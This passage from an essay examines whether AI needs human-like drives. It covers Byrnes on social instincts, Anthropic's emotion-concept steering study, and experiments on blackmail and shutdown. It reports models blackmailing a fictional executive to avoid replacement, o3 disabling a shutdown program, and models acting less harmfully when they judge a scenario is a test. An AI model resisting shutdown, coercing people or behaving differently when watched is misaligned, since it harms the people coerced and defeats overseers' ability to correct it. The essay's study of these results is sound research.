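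These cases show that an adult can be intelligent with unusual social drives, but not that a mind could become intelligent with none. Byrnes says sociopaths do have some social instincts, because they find manipulating people more interesting than manipulating toys. They also grew up among other people, who taught them to speak and passed on most of what they know.

Missing emotions may also make some things harder to learn. Joseph Newman and David Kosson reported in 1986 that offenders with psychopathy, the research term closest to Byrnes's "sociopath", were worse than other offenders at learning which responses to avoid when a task offered both rewards and punishments. They did about as well as the others when the task involved only punishments.

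According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists reject a more basic part of the theory, the idea that the cortex learns everything from scratch. If they are right, people may understand one another partly through innate machinery in the cortex. A designer would then find it harder to tell what she must copy to produce intelligence and what she can leave out.

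#### Leaving compassion out

Pinker finds the idea of a designed mind without human drives reassuring because it would lack the wish to dominate. Byrnes worries that it would also lack the drives that make people care about one another. He thinks moral arguments work only if they eventually appeal to something the listener already cares about. If a stranger insisted that you ought to have pebbles in your ears, you would keep asking why. An AI without social drives might respond the same way to "you ought not to hurt people."

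Byrnes expects developers to choose new drives because these are the obvious way to get useful work from a machine. Someone who wanted an AI to make money would probably reward it for increasing a bank balance. This would work for a while, but the AI might then become clever enough to raise it by borrowing money or hacking into the bank. A drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants sounds safer, but he says nobody knows how to write one.

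### Could a designer copy human compassion?

Byrnes wants researchers to find out how human social instincts work, so that developers could give an AI something similar. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) addresses the problem behind Marblestone's shame in front of an important scientist. A learned idea has to set off an innate reaction, but the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will hold the idea.

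Byrnes illustrates one kind of solution with geese. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns to follow a particular object, normally its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. He suggests that a crude detector in its brainstem responds to something roughly mother-like by sending a teaching signal to a learning circuit, which learns to recognise what the gosling is seeing. The teaching signal stops permanently after those hours, but the circuit keeps responding to the same object, and its output makes the gosling want to stay close. The genes have to supply only the crude detector, the timing and the connection to the following response. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and doesn't claim to have checked it against the research on geese.

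His proposal for people has more parts, including rough visual detection in the brainstem's superior colliculus, learning in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that seize a person's attention or change how fast she learns. An earlier online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains how a single circuit might produce two drives, compassion and the wish to be liked. Compassion amounts to wanting someone else, say Ahmed, to feel pleasure, while the wish to be liked amounts to wanting him to feel pleasure when he thinks about me. The circuit responds most strongly at moments such as just after Ahmed makes eye contact with me, when he is often thinking about me.

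The circuit may not exist. *Social drives 1*, a later post by Byrnes, describes it as centred on a few hypothesised groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He calls it the "compassion / spite circuit". If the same neurons make people enjoy both a friend's happiness and an enemy's misery, a developer who copied them would have to find a way to leave out the spite.

Another objection is that an AI's concepts would change as it learned. A circuit that correctly identified people early in training might respond to the wrong things after the AI reorganised its knowledge. Designers could let the circuit keep learning, but it would then learn partly from its own predictions. Byrnes thinks this might work, or might cause the circuit to respond to meaningless patterns. For the gosling, he suggests that a different mechanism could take over as the bird grows up.

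### Machines with bodily needs

Byrnes doesn't think an AI would need a physical body. He gives the example of Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish writer who had quadriplegia all his life. He also says that if hormones turned out to be important for intelligence, programmers could add virtual ones.

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that today's machines pursue goals but have no stake in the result. They propose giving machines needs by building robots from soft materials full of sensors. These robots could be damaged and would have to keep their internal states within safe limits. Such a robot would have its own reason to prefer some outcomes to others, and Man and Damasio think it might also develop something equivalent to feelings.

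A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low. Man and Damasio would go further and build a machine in which damage or shortage would affect the whole body and how well it could think. They tried a simple version with Hartmut Neven in 2022. Their program learned to recognise handwritten digits, and "consuming" a digit could raise or lower its own learning rate, so recognising digits correctly helped it keep working well. When the experimenters kept changing which label went with which digit, this program adapted better than an ordinary one, especially when the changes came quickly.

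The experiment suggests that a need can be useful to a learner. It doesn't show that the program felt anything, and people who reject premise 6 would say the same about a soft robot. The proposal also lacks the safeguard that Zador and LeCun rely on, because the robot would value its own survival from the start. Man and Damasio hope that empathy would make the robot safe by making it feel good or bad along with others. That would require solving the problem Byrnes is working on.

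### Emotion concepts inside language models

Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant. They neither copy it from a brain nor choose its drives one by one. Zador and LeCun are right that language models did not evolve, but the models learn from text written by people who did. Representing fear helps a model predict what a frightened character in that text will do next.

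Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words for emotions. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed them. The pattern for an emotion e was

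v(e) = (average activity for stories about e) − (average activity across all the emotions).

They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The resulting patterns depended on meaning, not just on emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" pattern became stronger.

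Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the patterns affected the model's choices. They listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between every pair. They used its answers to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" pattern tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

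They also "steered" the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity while it read about some of the activities. Adding the "blissful" pattern raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity the model had chosen over a rival half the time would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

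Smaller models seem to have similar representations. In 2025 Chenxi Wang and colleagues identified parts of two openly available models that helped produce emotional language. Adjusting those parts made the models express a chosen emotion in more than 99% of tests.

These patterns nearly meet a minimal definition of a drive, since they make the model more likely to choose some outcomes. But Sofroniew's team added the "blissful" pattern to the description of an activity, not to a lasting state of the model, which is more like making a meal look delicious than making someone hungry. They also found that the patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text, with no sign of a persistent emotional state belonging to the assistant. The model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so it may keep track of the assistant's emotions in another way. Still, nothing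 in these results builds up over time as hunger does, or lasts as a mood does.

#### Are they functional emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", and say this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even this goes too far. They say that an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how a person responds to it. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares someone to run, and these changes last until the danger passes. Goldenberg and Gross see some evidence of interpretation in Claude but none of that kind of reorganisation.

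They also object that Claude's patterns are too consistent, because the same human emotion produces different brain activity in different people and situations. This criticism is weaker, because averaging over 1,200 stories finds what they have in common and would produce a single pattern even if the model's activity varied a lot from story to story.

Their other test seems fair and feasible. Researchers could strengthen the "afraid" pattern, then measure whether the model gave more weight to threatening parts of a text, reached decisions in fewer steps and stayed that way for the rest of a long task. Goldenberg and Gross don't require a biological body or conscious feeling, and say they would accept that a model had emotions if it showed such changes.

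*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises the related possibility that a model trained on human writing may learn how fear relates to anger and shame without having any emotions of its own. Steering wouldn't rule this out, because strengthening a concept the model uses to predict text will naturally change the text. Better evidence would be an internal state that depended on what had happened to the system itself, in a way its training text couldn't fully explain. *How emotions affect LLMs*, from Stanford's Luo Lab, considers it debatable whether such studies teach us anything about how biological brains compute emotions.

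### Blackmail and shutdown experiments

Pinker wrote in 2018 that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab. Since then, several experiments have produced behaviour that looks like self-preservation, but only in artificial situations.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of 16 models by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the assistant and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. In a version with no threat and no conflict between the company's goals and the model's, most models never tried blackmail.

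Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar story to test their emotion patterns. Goldenberg and Gross report that the model blackmailed someone in 22% of runs without steering. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they steered the other way. *Desperation in LLMs* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) describes the blackmail as a way to avoid being shut down. These runs used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the version Anthropic released rarely behaves like this.

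Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested shutdown more directly in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model requested the next problem. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. The team later tested newer models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under some conditions, a model interfered in up to 97% of runs despite instructions not to.

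#### Four explanations

The models may have interfered because the instructions were unclear. They had to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during Palisade's test, and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, even over unfinished problems, it stopped interfering completely, as did o3 and o4-mini. Unclear instructions probably explain much of the original result. They explain Palisade's later tests less completely, because clearer instructions often reduced the interference but didn't always stop it.

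Training could have a similar effect even if a model isn't confused. When developers reward models for solving maths and programming problems, they may accidentally reward getting around obstacles more than following instructions. Palisade's researchers suggested this explanation. It would fit their finding that models from different companies behaved very differently, but those models also differ in many other ways. A good test would be to train two copies of one model, rewarding only one for stopping when asked.

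Omohundro and Bostrom would expect instrumental reasoning to explain this behaviour. A model that is switched off can't finish its problems, just as the chess robot can't play. But if that were the only reason, the behaviour should disappear when another system will do the job equally well. Lynch and colleagues told some models that their replacement would have the same goals, and most were still willing to do something harmful to avoid being replaced. Either these models had some aim besides the goal, or they weren't reasoning carefully about it.

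The remaining explanation is imitation. Human writing is full of people who fight for their lives, and of fictional computers that do the same. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the Sofroniew study, says that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. A desperate character in a thriller might well turn to blackmail, so it makes sense that strengthening "desperate" had this effect. Imitation could also explain why the models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more often when told that they would never run again. If they were only trying to finish the maths problems, this detail should have made no difference.

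An imitated fear of death could be as dangerous as a real one if the model acts on it. It could also combine with the other causes. For example, a model's "desperate" pattern could make the model more likely to reason its way to blackmail.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Developers have also since replaced the models tested.

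A more informative experiment would control for several of the explanations at once. The model would have finished its task, been instructed to put shutdown first, and been told that its successor had the same goals. If it still resisted shutdown, unclear instructions and instrumental reasoning would be unlikely causes. To test imitation, researchers could train a second model on text without stories about AIs that refuse to be switched off. Excluding all text about people who fear death would be much harder, because that would remove a large part of what people have written.
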